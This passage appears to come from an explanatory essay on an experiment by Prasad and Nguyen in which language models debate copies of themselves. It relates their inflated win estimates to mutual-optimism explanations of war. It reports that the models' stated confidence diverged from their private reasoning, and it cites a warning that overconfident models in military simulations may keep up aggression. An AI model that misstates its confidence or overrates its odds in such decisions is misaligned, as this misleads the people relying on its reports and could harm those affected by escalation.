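| Copies | 64.1% | 75.2% | 0.28 | 0.50 | 35.0% |
| Copies told the odds were 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0% |
| Copies shown each other's estimates | 63.5% | 74.2% | 0.27 | 0.48 | 33.3% |

Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' true chances always add up to 100%. The excess in their combined confidence is therefore an error, even though nobody could reliably establish who had won because Prasad and Nguyen's AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. They also found that the side opposing the motion won about 70% of the time. A well-calibrated model could have put its chances at 70% when opposing and 30% when proposing, but the two figures would still have added up to 100%.

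The last version is the closest to Fey and Ramsay's argument, because each model could see that its opponent also expected to win. Confidence still rose by 10.7 points, almost as much as the 11.1 points when estimates were private. A rational model that saw an identical copy of itself claim a 65% chance of winning should have moved towards 50%. The models may have treated each other's public estimates as bluffs, as governments often should, and their private reasoning differed from their stated confidence more in this version than in the others. But treating an opponent's estimate as a bluff wouldn't justify becoming more confident.

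A model's real chance of beating a copy of itself averages 50%, so an average estimate above that is overplacement by definition. Overprecision alone couldn't have produced it. But the models may not have been comparing themselves with their opponents at all. In a further test, Prasad and Nguyen told models that they faced a highly skilled debater, when the opponent was another copy. The average opening estimate was 63.9%, almost the same as the 64.1% against an opponent described as equally capable. If the estimates had reflected a belief that they were better than their opponents, the description should have lowered them. The models may instead have given a habitual answer. Prasad and Nguyen point out that the models' average is close to the 70% or so that people attach to words like "probably". The prompt also told the models to think of their estimates as bets in dollars, so some may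 have given the amount they would bet instead of a probability.

The rise during the debate is harder to attribute to habit. Under the model of win probabilities used for war, a 73% chance corresponds to a believed lead of 0.61 units of uncertainty, and an 83% chance to 0.96. The models could have come to see a lead more than 50% larger, their uncertainty could have shrunk by more than a third, or both could have changed by less. Some reduction in uncertainty is reasonable as more arguments come out, but it should make the side that is behind less confident, so the two sides' average should stay at 50%. In the debates where the prompt gave the odds as 50%, the average started at exactly 50% and rose by seven points, so the rise must include some new overplacement. Perhaps the models found their own speeches more convincing, which would fit Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models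 are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own.

Prasad and Nguyen largely prevented the rise by telling models to consider explicitly why the opponent could win. Average confidence then went from 67.0% to only 70.1%. Apparently the models could weigh the other side's case but usually gave it too little attention. This looks more like the mistake of the Alice who bets on a 4 than like a false belief about how precise one's own information is, though the experiment can't rule out either. The prompt hardly affected the opening overconfidence, and the excess at the end was still 0.40.

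People show a similar bias. In a study that Prasad and Nguyen cite, American college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average, an excess of 0.30. Their estimates varied much more than the models' did. The standard deviation was 35 points, compared with about 8 for the models' opening estimates against different opponents. People may have been responding to the particular debate, while the models gave much the same figure each time.

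A debate differs from a crisis in ways that limit the comparison with war. In Fey and Ramsay's argument, a rival's choice to fight is bad news about its strength, but the models had to debate, so they could learn nothing about an opponent's strength from its participation. An excess of 0.46 would rule out a deal in Fearon's example, where the costs of war add up to 0.4 of the prize, but the models couldn't offer a settlement or concede, and they faced no penalty for losing. Each model also had to argue for its assigned side, which may have encouraged it to sound sure of winning.

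Simulated crises would be closer to real ones. Prasad and Nguyen cite a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues of language models making military and diplomatic decisions, and they warn that overconfident models may continue aggression because they overrate their chances of victory. To test the mutual optimism account, such a simulation would have to let both sides make offers and record each model's estimated chance of winning before and after the rival refused one. It would also need the separate strength estimates and ranges that the 2006 wargames lacked, to compare with the strengths the designers set. If a refusal left the estimates unchanged, researchers could see whether the model had overrated its own army, trusted its own reports too much, or never considered why the rival had refused.
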